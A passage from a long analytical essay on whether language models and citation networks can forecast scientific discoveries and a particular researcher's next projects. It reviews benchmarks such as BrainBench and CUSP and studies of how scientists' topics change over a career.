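A walk might pass from a property to a scientist who has studied it, then to a co-author, and then to a material the co-author has worked on. Connections like these might lead someone to think of testing that material for the property. The program removes the authors' names from the walks and trains an embedding on what is left, treating each walk as a sentence. Materials that are easy to reach from the property through people end up close to it in the embedding.

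With the same 1.5 million abstracts as Tshitoyan and colleagues and a 2001 cutoff, the model that included authors roughly doubled Word2vec's precision in the top 50 predictions for three energy-related properties. Not all of the gain came from including authors. A version that walked only through materials and properties still did much better than Word2vec, probably because it also ignored the many irrelevant words in the abstracts. A test on new uses for about 4,000 approved drugs gives a cleaner comparison, because models that included authors had 43% higher precision than otherwise identical models without them.

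The gains were largest for COVID-19. Within a year of the 2020 cutoff, researchers had begun clinical trials of 36% to 38% of the predicted treatments, compared with 10% of those predicted from text alone. They started two trials of one predicted treatment, the hormone progesterone, partly because the disease was killing fewer women than men. But a trial shows only that somebody thought a drug worth testing, so a drug that failed its trial would still have counted as a successful prediction.

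The same network can also predict who will make a discovery. Sourati and Evans listed the 50 authors most closely connected to each property. Averaged over 17 cutoff years, 40% of those listed published a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material in the year after the cutoff (ferroelectrics have an electric polarisation that can be reversed). For solar-cell materials, the figure was 20%. Many of them were probably already prolific in the subject, so a list of its most active authors would be a useful baseline. The forecast also finds people for a given topic, which is the reverse of what an emulation has to do.

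### Ideas that people would miss

A model that can predict which ideas scientists are likely to have can also be used to avoid those ideas. Sourati and Evans gave each candidate material two scores: how plausible it looked from the text, and how far it was from the property in the network of authors. A setting β, from −1 to 1, controlled how the scores were combined. Negative values favoured ideas that scientists could easily reach, and positive values favoured ideas that were hard to reach. At zero, only plausibility counted.

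As β rose above zero, far fewer predictions appeared in later papers, and those that did generally took longer. The team judged the unpublished ideas for energy materials with physical calculations. For diseases, they measured how close a drug's targets were to the disease in networks of interacting proteins. By these measures, average quality did not fall much until β reached about 0.4. The best balance was usually between 0.2 and 0.3, where the ideas still looked promising but scientists were unlikely to think of them.

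These are calculations, not experiments, so they don't prove that the ideas would work. But they suggest that predicting what is true is a different task from predicting what scientists will do. A model built to predict what is true could do that very well and still fail a temporal holdout test.

### What a link leaves out

A concept network can include a method as a node, but its links don't record how anyone used the method. An edge between "truth probe" and "negation" would look the same whether probes succeeded or failed on negated sentences. It also couldn't show whether Okello translated her old sentences or collected new ones. Tshitoyan and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in Word2vec, which handles negation poorly. This affected their work less because abstracts mostly report positive results.

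New concepts are harder to forecast. The phrase "topological insulator", the name of a material that conducts electricity only on its surface, was too rare to get an embedding in Tshitoyan's collection until 2011, so no ranking from an earlier cutoff could have used it. Link prediction has the same limit because it can only join concepts already on the list. Yoon and colleagues tested their system on concepts missing from its training pairs, but those concepts came from real papers, so the system didn't have to generate them.

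*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that literature-based discovery should work with claims and evidence, not just with words that appear together. *Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sony AI system of the same name that partly does this. The system predicts which of 23 types of relation, such as "decreases the expression of", will hold between two biomedical entities. It combines a network of 7.1 million dated facts with a language model that reads sentences about each entity.

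The team tested the system from cutoffs in 1990, 2000 and 2010. For each two-year period in the decade after each cutoff, they measured recall, the share of newly reported relations that the system had predicted. Average recall across relation types fell by only 8% between the earliest and latest periods, and the pattern was almost the same for all three cutoffs. They didn't measure precision in these tests, because a prediction that looks wrong after ten years may be a discovery nobody has made yet.

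Leakage could have improved the results, because the language model, Mistral 7B, may have seen later discoveries in its training data. The model dates from May 2024, and its training data has no stated cutoff. Besold and colleagues call leakage very unlikely because the system reads only sentences from before the test's cutoff, but that seems optimistic for a test that starts in 1990. An earlier version of the system without a language model performed about as well overall with a 2020 cutoff, so leakage can't explain most of the result. Still, adding the language model raised recall averaged over relation types from 46% to 61%, and some of that gain could come from the model's knowledge of later discoveries.

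Laboratory tests of new predictions avoid this problem. Biologists chose three from about 1.5 million hypotheses related to ageing, and an outside laboratory found support for two. One of those two was that the gene RAF1 decreases the expression of the gene TNF, and TNF expression rose when the laboratory blocked RAF1. But we can infer little about the accuracy of the remaining hypotheses from three that experts picked as the most interesting.

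Hakken can therefore predict whether an effect is an increase or a decrease, which an ordinary link can't show. But its score is the same whichever order a pair is entered in, so the score alone can't show whether RAF1 lowers TNF or TNF lowers RAF1. It also can't yet represent quantities or the conditions under which a relation holds, such as the negation in Okello's result.

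## Can language models forecast what a field will find next?

Language models can beat experts at choosing between two possible results. They do much worse at ranking many outcomes, proposing the approach that researchers will take, and predicting when an advance will come. Unlike the concept networks in the previous section, they can express a whole finding, such as "truth probes fail on negated sentences".

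Forecasting a field involves three tasks: predicting the result of a described experiment, what researchers will study, and when they will reach a milestone. The second task matters most for an emulation of Okello, because she chose her questions but couldn't know the answers in advance. The emulation also needs some of her skill at the first, since researchers pick experiments partly by guessing how they will turn out.

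### Choosing between two results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test called BrainBench. The team took abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* and changed the findings, for example by turning "decreases" into "increases", but left the background and methods alone. Models and neuroscientists then had to pick the real abstract from each pair. The team counted the version with lower perplexity as a model's choice. On 200 pairs, the models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%.

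The models don't seem to have beaten the experts by memorizing the test abstracts. They did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model that the team trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without the test abstracts, also beat the experts.

But an abstract is easier to judge than a planned experiment, because authors already know the result when they write the opening sentences and choose background that leads up to it. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences. The team takes this as evidence that the models combine information about methods and results, but the models may also have picked up hints in the background. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excel at BrainBench, so success on the test probably doesn't depend on reasoning about the brain as a scientist would.

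In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set a harder task, using text that contained no results. They gave a model two methods for the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot, and asked which would work better.

1. They took pairs of methods that a single paper had compared, and had a language model summarise each method without its results.
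2. They counted the method that won on more benchmarks as the better one, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for papers from before its cutoff of 1 June 2024.
4. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method had appeared after that date.

The fine-tuned system was right 77% of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which the team calls no better than guessing. That may be too harsh, because the team asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gave credit only if both answers were right. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that random answers would score 25% under this rule. A model that picked one method at random and chose it both times would score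 50%.

In a small comparison with people, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 difficult pairs, with five people on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the expert who had done best on each topic raised the human score to 27.

A new method usually beats the older ones in the paper that introduces it, so a model could do well by favouring whatever looks newer. The team found that accuracy varied little with which method was newer. They also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which rules out leakage, and it got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

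Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on a similar task. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But they split the ideas from each period between training and testing, so this was not a temporal holdout test. Training still helped on papers from 2024 onwards about subjects outside language processing, but the model scored 45.7% on them, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%.

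### Predicting results without two choices

Models are less accurate when there are more possible answers. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, drawn from papers published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others required a number or an explanation. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%.

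The experts were better than the models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they rated the outcome. This difference matters more than a few points of average accuracy to someone deciding which experiments to skip.

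Newer models have improved but have not solved the problem. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark, tested how well AI agents could rank laboratory experiments by their measured outcome, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. The agents had up to eight hours and could search the web and run simulations. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real rankings, which averages 0 for random guesses. On 100 tasks from published papers, the best of thirteen set-ups scored 0.478 and the worst 0.227. The team chose many of the tasks partly because they were difficult for GPT-6 Astra, so scores on ordinary experiments might be higher.

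Another 16 tasks came from unpublished experiments and were chosen without using any model's scores. Twelve of the thirteen set-ups did significantly better than chance on these tasks. This is good evidence of real forecasting ability, because no model could have read the results.

*ScienceMeter* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learning from recent papers helps a model with claims from later ones. It measured "knowledge projection", the share of later claims on which a model went from unsure to both correct and confident. The best methods averaged 37.7%. This is a weaker result than predicting 37.7% of future discoveries, because in one of the two tasks the model only had to judge a claim that another model had written. Some claims were also broad, such as the claim that a type of brain cell plays both a harmful and a protective role in Alzheimer's disease.

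### Proposing what researchers will study

A forerunner of current work on proposals tried to predict the wording of future abstracts. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on language-processing abstracts from 2003 to 2019 and tested it on those from 2021. They added a correction to the model's usual score for each possible next word:

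new score = usual score + trend,

where a small network estimates the trend from how researchers used that word in recent years. "Pretrain", for example, became much more common after 2018. In the best version, the correction also depended on the words already in the abstract. Its perplexity on the 2021 abstracts was 19.8, compared with 21.1 for a GPT-2 fine-tuned on only the three most recent years.

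The improvement came more from new methods than from new problems. Human evaluators found a new method in 50% of the best model's abstracts and 25% of those from a GPT-2 trained on all the years. They found a new problem in 17% of each model's abstracts. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its original training data could not have included the 2021 abstracts.

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals*, Wang and colleagues trained models to write whole proposals. They made the training examples by working backwards from papers at three machine-learning conferences in 2024:

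1. A language model extracts the paper's research question, leaving out its solution.
2. It picks up to five earlier papers from the reference list that probably inspired the work.
3. It writes the proposal that the researchers might have written beforehand, with reasoning that leads from gaps in the earlier papers to the new method.
4. The team fine-tunes a smaller model to produce this reasoning and proposal from the question and the earlier papers.

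The model therefore learns by imitating reconstructed proposals. The team uses the score, which measures a proposal's similarity to the closest later paper, only for testing. On questions from 2025 papers, training raised the score of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100, a relative gain of 10.6%. Two smaller models gained about 5%. When the team left out the reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B reached only 65.1.

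Much of the model's score came from being given the research question. Before any training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 62.6 with the question alone and 51.3 with the earlier papers alone. An emulation of Okello would have no such question. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their score favours mainstream and incremental work, because most later papers are of that kind. A model trained this way might predict the field well but miss Okello's more unusual projects.

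In *Priced Guidance*, Wen and colleagues measured how much help a model needs to reach a specific idea from a later paper. As in Twenty Questions, the model asks about the hidden paper, but its questions are multiple-choice, such as what the paper's topic is, and it assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, which has seen a summary of the paper, picks an answer. That answer counts as −log₂ p bits of help, where p is the probability the first model gave it. The questions continue until a judge accepts the first model's idea as essentially the same as the paper's.

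Fable 5.1 needed the least help of the five models, with a median of 69.9 bits across 87 papers. If the questions total K bits, a model choosing its own answers at random would pick the same ones with probability 2⁻ᴷ, or about one in 10²¹ for 69.9 bits. This is a lower limit on the model's chance of reaching the idea unaided, because other answers could lead to the same idea.

Language models have trouble identifying the advances behind a contribution, even when they are told what the contribution is. *SciPaths* (2026) gives a model a target contribution and the earlier literature, then asks it to name the advances that the target depends on. The best model's F score was only 0.189 out of 1.

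### Whether, how and when an advance will happen

The broadest test covers forecasts of whether, how and when an advance will happen. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a benchmark called CUSP from 4,760 advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Those in the natural sciences come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and those in AI from lists of popular papers and benchmark leaderboards. Language models turned them into 17,429 questions of four kinds:

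- Will this advance happen by a given date? Some questions describe an altered finding, for which the right answer is no.
- Which of four approaches will achieve it?
- What method could solve the problem? The model writes its own proposal, and an LLM judge scores it from 0 to 10.
- In which month will the advance become public?

To limit leakage, the team dated each advance by its earliest appearance in databases of papers and preprints, and kept newly coined names out of the questions. The judge, which could search the web, rejected proposals that mentioned later work. The table gives the results for advances after each model's training cutoff.

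| Model | Training cutoff | Whether (chance 50%) | Which approach (chance 25%) | Own proposal (0–10) | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.04 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.02 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.18 | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.26 | 26 months late |
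| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.86 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.49 | 4 months late |

GPT-5.4 was 26 points better than GPT-4o at recognising the right approach, but slightly worse at predicting whether the advance would happen. Wu and colleagues conclude that models with strong scientific reasoning are not reliably good at forecasting.

The scores on whether an advance will happen are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its cutoff, many of which it could have read about in training, so something besides forecasting must also make these questions hard for it.

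The test's design also makes the predicted dates look late, because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose ten advances will arrive over the next ten years, one each year, and nobody can tell which will come first. The middle of the decade is a sensible guess for each, but a tester who looks only at the one that arrived in the first year will judge that guess about four years late. Wu and colleagues found that always giving the average date of the later advances beat every model, but nobody forecasting at the cutoff could have known that average.

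They have also begun to record forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. This avoids the problem if they eventually score all the questions, including those about slow or failed advances. In one early example, the leading score on a benchmark for computer-using agents reached 83% in May 2026, earlier than any model had predicted.

To test whether the models simply lacked knowledge, the team gave them web search for 500 of the advances. For GPT-5.4, searching only pages from before the cutoff raised the date score by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the time limit raised it by another 0.44, a difference the team calls the forecasting gap. But without a time limit a model can look up the answer, so even the best possible forecaster could not match that score.

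People did better than GPT-4o given the same evidence. On 100 advances in AI, people correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 73.0% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. They were right about the approach 67.0% of the time, compared with 40.0%. So earlier evidence seems to help answer these questions. However, the team recruited people after many of the events had happened and relied on them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models at recognising approaches, so the comparison doesn't show that people would beat current models.

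### Why reasoning and forecasting might come apart

Several approaches to a problem may be sound, but researchers pursue only a few of them. Reasoning can rule out unsound approaches without showing which sound one somebody will choose. This may be why GPT-5.4 did well when it was given four options and less well when it was given none. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score for how specific a proposal was rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while the score for alignment rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Wu and colleagues treat alignment as closeness to the approach that succeeded, but elsewhere they define it as how directly a proposal addresses the problem, so this evidence is hard to interpret.

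Good reasoning can also fail because of how testers choose the questions. Testers asked GPT-5.4 whether, by December 2025, researchers would show that a certain kind of drug increases morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 said no, because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. That answer is sensible for most specific findings, but this question came from a paper that had already reported the result.

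Some results depend on facts that nobody has measured yet, and more thinking can't supply them. Tu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's rankings did not detectably improve at its highest effort setting, which typically took 4.8 times as long. The agents' rankings correlated more strongly with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). The agents seem to have shared plausible but mistaken assumptions, and some ran elaborate simulations of quantities that had little to do with the outcome.

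Forecasting may also depend more on experience of how similar experiments turned out than on argument. Wen, Si and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 reached 77% accuracy when they trained it only on which method had won, but about 48% when they also trained it on its own written reasoning. They suspect that the reasoning was poor. Mule and colleagues later rewarded a model for reasoning its way to the right answer and reached 71% to 73%, still below the 77.1% from training on the answers alone. On subjects outside language processing, though, two versions of the reasoning model scored 48.4% and 49.1%, slightly above the 45.7% from answers alone. Reasoning may help a model with unfamiliar subjects, although the better of the two versions often gave only superficial reasons.

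A model that forecasts poorly may still be a good researcher, because researchers can run an experiment and change their minds. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of AI experiments, and a separate agent ran them and reported the results. Opus 5.5 reached the same results as the best human expert on each task with less than half the computing time on average (a ratio of 2.3, with an uncertainty range from 1.15 to 4.37). A model in a temporal holdout test gets no such feedback. Some of Okello's choices in her later papers may depend on results she got after 2022, which the emulation doesn't have.

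### What an emulation has to beat

A faithful emulation of Okello should expect what she expected in 2022, even where she was wrong, so predicting experimental results better than she did doesn't make it more faithful. On BrainBench, models and experts mostly found different abstracts difficult. The correlation in difficulty was only 0.15 between models and experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. If Okello's old grant applications include predictions, the tester can compare the emulation's forecasts with those as well as with the results.

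The emulation must predict her choice of topics, questions and methods better than a general model that has information about the field but not about her. *PreScience* compares predictions with individual papers, which is closer to what this test requires than the field-wide hit rates in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, which favored broad forecasts.

The two models should share a base model and cutoff date. The tester could fine-tune one copy on Okello's 88 documents and another on the same amount of text by other people who study probes. Otherwise the emulation might do better just because it had more training on the subject. The method from *Priced Guidance* could then measure the difference. If the general copy needs 70 bits of help to reach the central idea of Okello's next paper and the emulation needs 62, training on her work has reduced the help needed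 by 8 bits. If both need 70, the test gives no evidence that training on her work added anything to what the field's literature already provided.

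## How predictable is a scientist's path from one problem to the next?

Scientists usually stay close to what they have already worked on, so their past papers are often enough to guess the general area of the next one. The particular project is much harder to predict, and so is the timing of their most influential work. Most of the evidence comes from statistical studies of thousands of publication records. A tester who has only Okello's few papers can use these studies to estimate how well a persistence baseline will do and how surprising a change of topic should be.

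### How far interests move over a career

*Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (Jia, Wang and Szymanski, 2017) compared the early and late papers of 14,715 physicists. It used papers published from 1976 to 2009 in the journals of the American Physical Society, which label each paper with codes for 67 main topics, such as superconductivity or nuclear structure.

1. They took each physicist's first eight and last eight papers in these journals.
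2. For each set of eight, they worked out the average share of each topic, which gives a list of 67 numbers.
3. They took the cosine between the early list and the late one, as testers do with embeddings, and subtracted it from 1 to get the change of interest, J.

J is 0 if the physicist worked on the same topics in the same proportions at both stages, and 1 if the two stages have no topic in common. If half of Okello's first eight papers were about probes and half about jailbreaks, and her last eight were all about probes, J would be 0.29.

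Most physicists had changed little, and the share of physicists fell roughly exponentially as J increased. A few had changed completely. The data may understate how common such changes are, because a physicist who moved into biology would probably have published the later papers in journals the data don't cover.

Jia and colleagues identify three habits behind this pattern, and tested each by altering the publication records to remove it.

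- Physicists return again and again to a few core subjects. When the team kept only the first paper on each subject, moderate change became the most common result.
- They return to recent subjects more than to old ones. When the team shuffled the order of each person's papers, large changes became much rarer.
- They move to subjects related to their current ones. When the team replaced each person's subjects with random ones from across physics, most people seemed to have changed a great deal.

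A simple model, based on Isaac Newton's description of himself as a boy finding shells on the seashore, reproduces the pattern. In the model, a scientist walks along a line of sites, stepping left or right at random. About one site in five has a pile of shells, each representing a paper, and the scientist picks up one shell on each visit until the pile runs out. A few piles are very large. Each stretch of 35 sites has three topics, and neighbouring stretches share two of them.

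Large changes are rare in this model because a random walker keeps retracing its steps. After 1,000 steps, it is typically only about 32 sites from where it started, less than the length of one stretch. But each step is equally likely to go either way, so the model can't predict which way a particular person will go. This makes it useless as an emulation, even though it can match the distribution for a whole population.

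The habit of returning to recent subjects is more useful to a tester because it suggests that a persistence baseline should give more weight to Okello's latest papers than to the average of all her work.

### Many switches are returns

A physicist who changes topic from one paper to the next may only be returning to an older project. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, using the records of 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the same society's journals. For each physicist, they linked any two papers that shared a reference, then used a program to divide the network into clusters of closely linked papers. They treated each cluster of at least three papers as a major topic.

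Most of these physicists had only a few major topics. For half of them, the three largest clusters contained more than 70% of their papers. The probability of switching between major topics from one paper to the next was low early in a career and peaked around the twentieth year.

Physicists who started their careers between 1970 and 1980 switched topics more often than those who started between 1950 and 1960, although the number of topics per person hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues conclude that physicists used to work on one topic for a long time before moving to another, while more recent ones work on several at once.

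A forecast that the next paper will be on the same topic as the last one should therefore do worse for recent scientists than for earlier ones, though a forecast that it will be on any of the person's existing topics may do no worse. In the 2018 preprint, Zeng and colleagues describe a model in which a scientist starts each new paper either from the last one or, with probability p, from a randomly chosen earlier one. When p was 0.6, the model matched the real average of about 1.8 major topics a year. This suggests that a tester should include a baseline that draws on all of Okello's earlier topics, although it doesn't prove that scientists choose projects this way.

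The clusters would cause leakage in a temporal holdout test, because the program forms them from a person's whole career. A later paper can merge two groups of earlier papers that nobody would have treated as one topic at the time. To use this method on Okello, the tester would have to form the clusters from papers before the cutoff date and then assign the later papers to them.

### Familiar combinations are the norm

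Scientists also tend to work with combinations that their field already knows. Foster, Rzhetsky and James Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used 6.4 million biomedical abstracts labelled with the chemicals they cover, and treated two chemicals in the same article as linked. Of the links in papers from 1983 to 2008, 85.8% repeated a link already in the literature, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical.

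These shares hardly changed over 25 years, even though the ratio of untried to tried links between known chemicals rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Scientists do not seem to have responded much to the growing choice, though many of the untried links were probably worthless.

The published version of the study, which appeared in 2015, found that more than 60% of papers contained no new links, according to PsyPost's *Pressure to publish or perish may discourage innovative research, UCLA study suggests* (2015). This is lower than 85.8% because a paper can contain many links, and a single new one excludes it from the group.

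Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists have good reason to be cautious. Papers with only familiar links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link between known chemicals. A familiar project therefore gets more citations on average if a project on a new link is more than 24% less likely to succeed (0.76 × 11.00 is about 8.4). The team could not measure failure rates, because failed projects seldom produce papers.

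The counts cover the whole field, so they don't show how often individual scientists repeat themselves. A scientist may be writing about a link for the first time even if others in the field have already written about it. The counts are still another reason to compare the emulation with a field baseline.

### Predicting the sources of the next paper

Few of these studies try to predict what a researcher will do next. *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026) comes closer by testing whether a researcher's past papers predict what the next one will cite. Its test uses no information about the new project, unlike *MirrorMind*, which has a language model choose the next paper from ten.

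Each case starts from a paper the researcher has written. A search program receives only the papers the researcher published before that one, and ranks up to 2.33 million older works by anyone. The program scores a hit if its top 100 includes at least one work that the researcher had never cited before and cites in their next paper as last author. In many fields, the last author is the head of the group.

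Across 134,314 cases, seven programs that used the researcher's history scored a hit 30% to 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a list of the most cited works. Some of the programs rely on language models that might have seen the later papers in training. But a simple keyword search, which can't have this problem, scored a hit 29.7% of the time, so prior exposure to the later papers explains little of the result.

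Much of this information is specific to the person. Pandey and colleagues repeated the searches with the histories of three other researchers who worked on similar subjects. On a measure that gives more credit for relevant works near the top of the list, the researcher's own history scored 6.3 to 6.9 times as high as the average of the three.

A program can score a hit without coming close to predicting the project. One program that scored a hit in 32% of cases found, on average, only 9% of the works it was meant to find. Its hit rate rose substantially when the team added the next paper's title to the search, and rose again when they added the abstract, so a good deal of information about the new project was missing from the researcher's history. Even a correct prediction of every source wouldn't establish what the paper is about, because researchers can cite the same work for very different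 purposes.

Some of the missing information probably comes from other people. *Collaboration and topic switches in science* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2024) found that scholars with more previous collaborators are more likely to start on a new topic. In *MUSES*, the same program's hit rate fell from 32% to 29% when works that recent co-authors had already cited no longer counted. It may therefore help to give the emulation papers that Okello's co-authors wrote before the cutoff, as well as her own. *PreScience* includes a task in which a model must predict a researcher's co-authors on their next paper after a given date.

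### The most cited paper can come at any time

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes a "random-impact rule", under which a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they write. It illustrates the rule with two Nobel laureates: Frank Wilczek, who won for his first paper, and John Fenn, who won for work he published late in life, after Yale had made him retire.

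The team studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. They then shuffled these counts among each person's papers. The most cited paper fell at much the same points in the shuffled careers as in the real ones, and in both it tended to come in the first 20 years. This tendency comes from changes in how many papers physicists publish each year, not from changes in how good each paper is.

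Some scientists are nevertheless cited much more than others throughout their careers. To account for this, the team proposed the Q model:

c = Qp

Here c is the number of citations a paper receives in ten years. Q is a constant for each scientist, and p is the paper's luck, drawn at random from the same distribution for everyone. The team estimates Q from a scientist's record as

Q = exp(average of ln c − 0.92),

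where 0.92 is the average of ln p in their data. A scientist whose papers received 10, 20 and 80 citations would have a Q of about 10, although three papers are too few for a reliable estimate. The error falls below 10% only after about 20 papers.

Luck varies much more than Q. The variance of ln p is 0.93 and that of ln Q is 0.21, so in this model differences between scientists account for only about 18% of the variation in the logarithm of citations. The model is therefore of some use for predicting a scientist's total citations but of little use for predicting those of any one paper. The team used the first 20 papers to forecast each scientist's h-index after 40 papers. (An h-index of 15 means that 15 of the papers have at least 15 citations each.) The actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of scientists, well short of the 95% expected if the errors were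 normally distributed and the model's uncertainty estimates were correct.

The team confirmed the rule in six disciplines besides physics, and *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that the rule and the model also fit careers in other creative fields. The team describes Q as an ability to make the most of a project, but also says that it could reflect a scientist's education, institution or field. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an improved version of an older model, in which scientists copy citations at random from other papers, could explain the same findings.

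The rule affects what a short test can show, even though an emulation of Okello doesn't need to know which of her papers will become famous. If Okello has written 21 papers by the end of the test and the last three are the target work, those three have only a one in seven chance of including her most cited paper. The test will mostly measure how well the emulation predicts her ordinary papers, while people who want to copy a researcher are probably most interested in the best ones.

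### Hot streaks

A scientist's biggest successes each come at a random point in their career, but they tend to come close together. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that a scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. In a career of 20 papers, two randomly chosen papers are consecutive 10% of the time, so the same ratio would raise this to about 16%.

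Their explanation is that scientists have a normal level of performance and, for a limited period, a higher one. When they fitted this model to 20,040 scientists, 90% had at least one such hot streak, and most of those had only one. Streaks typically lasted about 3.7 years. Scientists published no more papers than usual during a streak, and a streak was equally likely to start at any point in their sequence of papers, which is why each big success, taken alone, seems to come at random. Hot streaks also mean that Q can't be perfectly constant, and Sinatra and colleagues found that it varied slightly more than their model allowed for about a quarter of their physicists.

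A later study looked for signs that a streak was about to begin. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, measured how widely a scientist's papers were spread over different topics:

H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln n,

where pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i and n is the number of papers. H is 0 if all the papers are on one topic and 1 if each is on a different one. Six papers divided equally between two topics give 0.39.

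Scientists tended to spread their work more widely than usual before a streak and to concentrate on fewer topics once it began. A streak was 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin when exploration was followed by focus. Exploration without later focus made a streak less likely than the baseline, as did focus without earlier exploration.

The effect is modest, and a forecaster could make little use of it. The team identified streaks from citations collected over ten years, so nobody at the cutoff date would know that a streak was starting. It would also be hard to distinguish the start of a long period of focus from two similar papers in a row.

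The team also tried to predict which of a scientist's earlier topics would become the focus of the streak. The chosen topic was less likely to be the most recent, most cited or most popular one than one of the others. A program that used these features and the size of the scientist's teams was right 89% of the time. Accuracy can be misleading here, because if a scientist has explored nine topics and pursues one, a program that answers "no" for every topic is also right 89% of the time. The AUC of 0.83 is better evidence that the choice is partly predictable. But this prediction also starts from a known streak, so no one could have made it at the time.

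### The cost of a pivot

Pivots seem to go badly, which is one reason to expect few of them. Hill and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less influence the new work tends to have, an effect they call the pivot penalty. Their measure of distance is similar to J but compares the journals a new paper cites with those the researcher cited before. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues found that physicists with the most citations per paper switched topics less than average at every stage of their careers.

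Neither result proves that pivoting causes the loss. Some people may pivot because their earlier work was going badly. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of Hill and colleagues' work, raises other possible explanations, including changes in what journals want and in when rewards arrive. The reviewer also questions the use of journals instead of fields and says the study gives too little attention to the benefits of pivoting.

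Some evidence suggests that researchers are penalised for changing fields even before they produce work in the new one. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral applicants who had moved an average distance from their earlier field were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted. The overall acceptance rate was 15.0%, so this is a relative fall of 5.3%. The penalty seemed smaller for applicants with a recommender in the new field, but on the study's main measure the difference could have been due to chance.

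A pivot is different from an original idea. A biochemist who finds a new connection within a familiar speciality has done something original without pivoting, while one who moves to an unfamiliar subject may only repeat what others there already know. Foster and colleagues found that papers with connections new to the field received more citations on average.

The penalty is another reason not to limit the target work to a researcher's best-known papers. If pivots receive fewer citations, such a test will include too few of them and overstate the persistence baseline's accuracy.

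### From thousands of careers to one

An average over many careers may not describe any of them. Suppose that seven researchers in ten always stay on their topic and three change it with every paper. The average probability of a change is 30%, but each researcher's own probability is either 0% or 100%. Okello's own record is a better guide, but her 18 papers before the cutoff contain only 17 steps from one paper to the next. If she stayed on the same topic in 13 of them, a baseline that always predicts no change would have been right 76% of the time. With so few steps, her true rate of staying on topic could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 90%.

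If each paper has a 76% chance of staying on topic, the chance of at least one change of topic in three papers is about 55%, so it isn't surprising that one of Okello's three later papers moved away from probes. But an emulation couldn't predict from her record of switching that the new topic would be tracing a model's behaviour back to its training documents. It would need more specific evidence, such as a remark in one of her old blog posts or the interests of a new co-author.

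## Does knowing the researcher add anything to knowing the field?

Knowing the researcher helps, but how much depends on the task. A researcher's own papers are a far better guide to what they will cite next than the papers of similar researchers. But when a model's input already includes the earlier work a new paper builds on, adding the authors' previous papers barely improves its prediction of what the paper says. Nobody seems to have measured the gain for a full emulation of one person.

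### Measuring the gain

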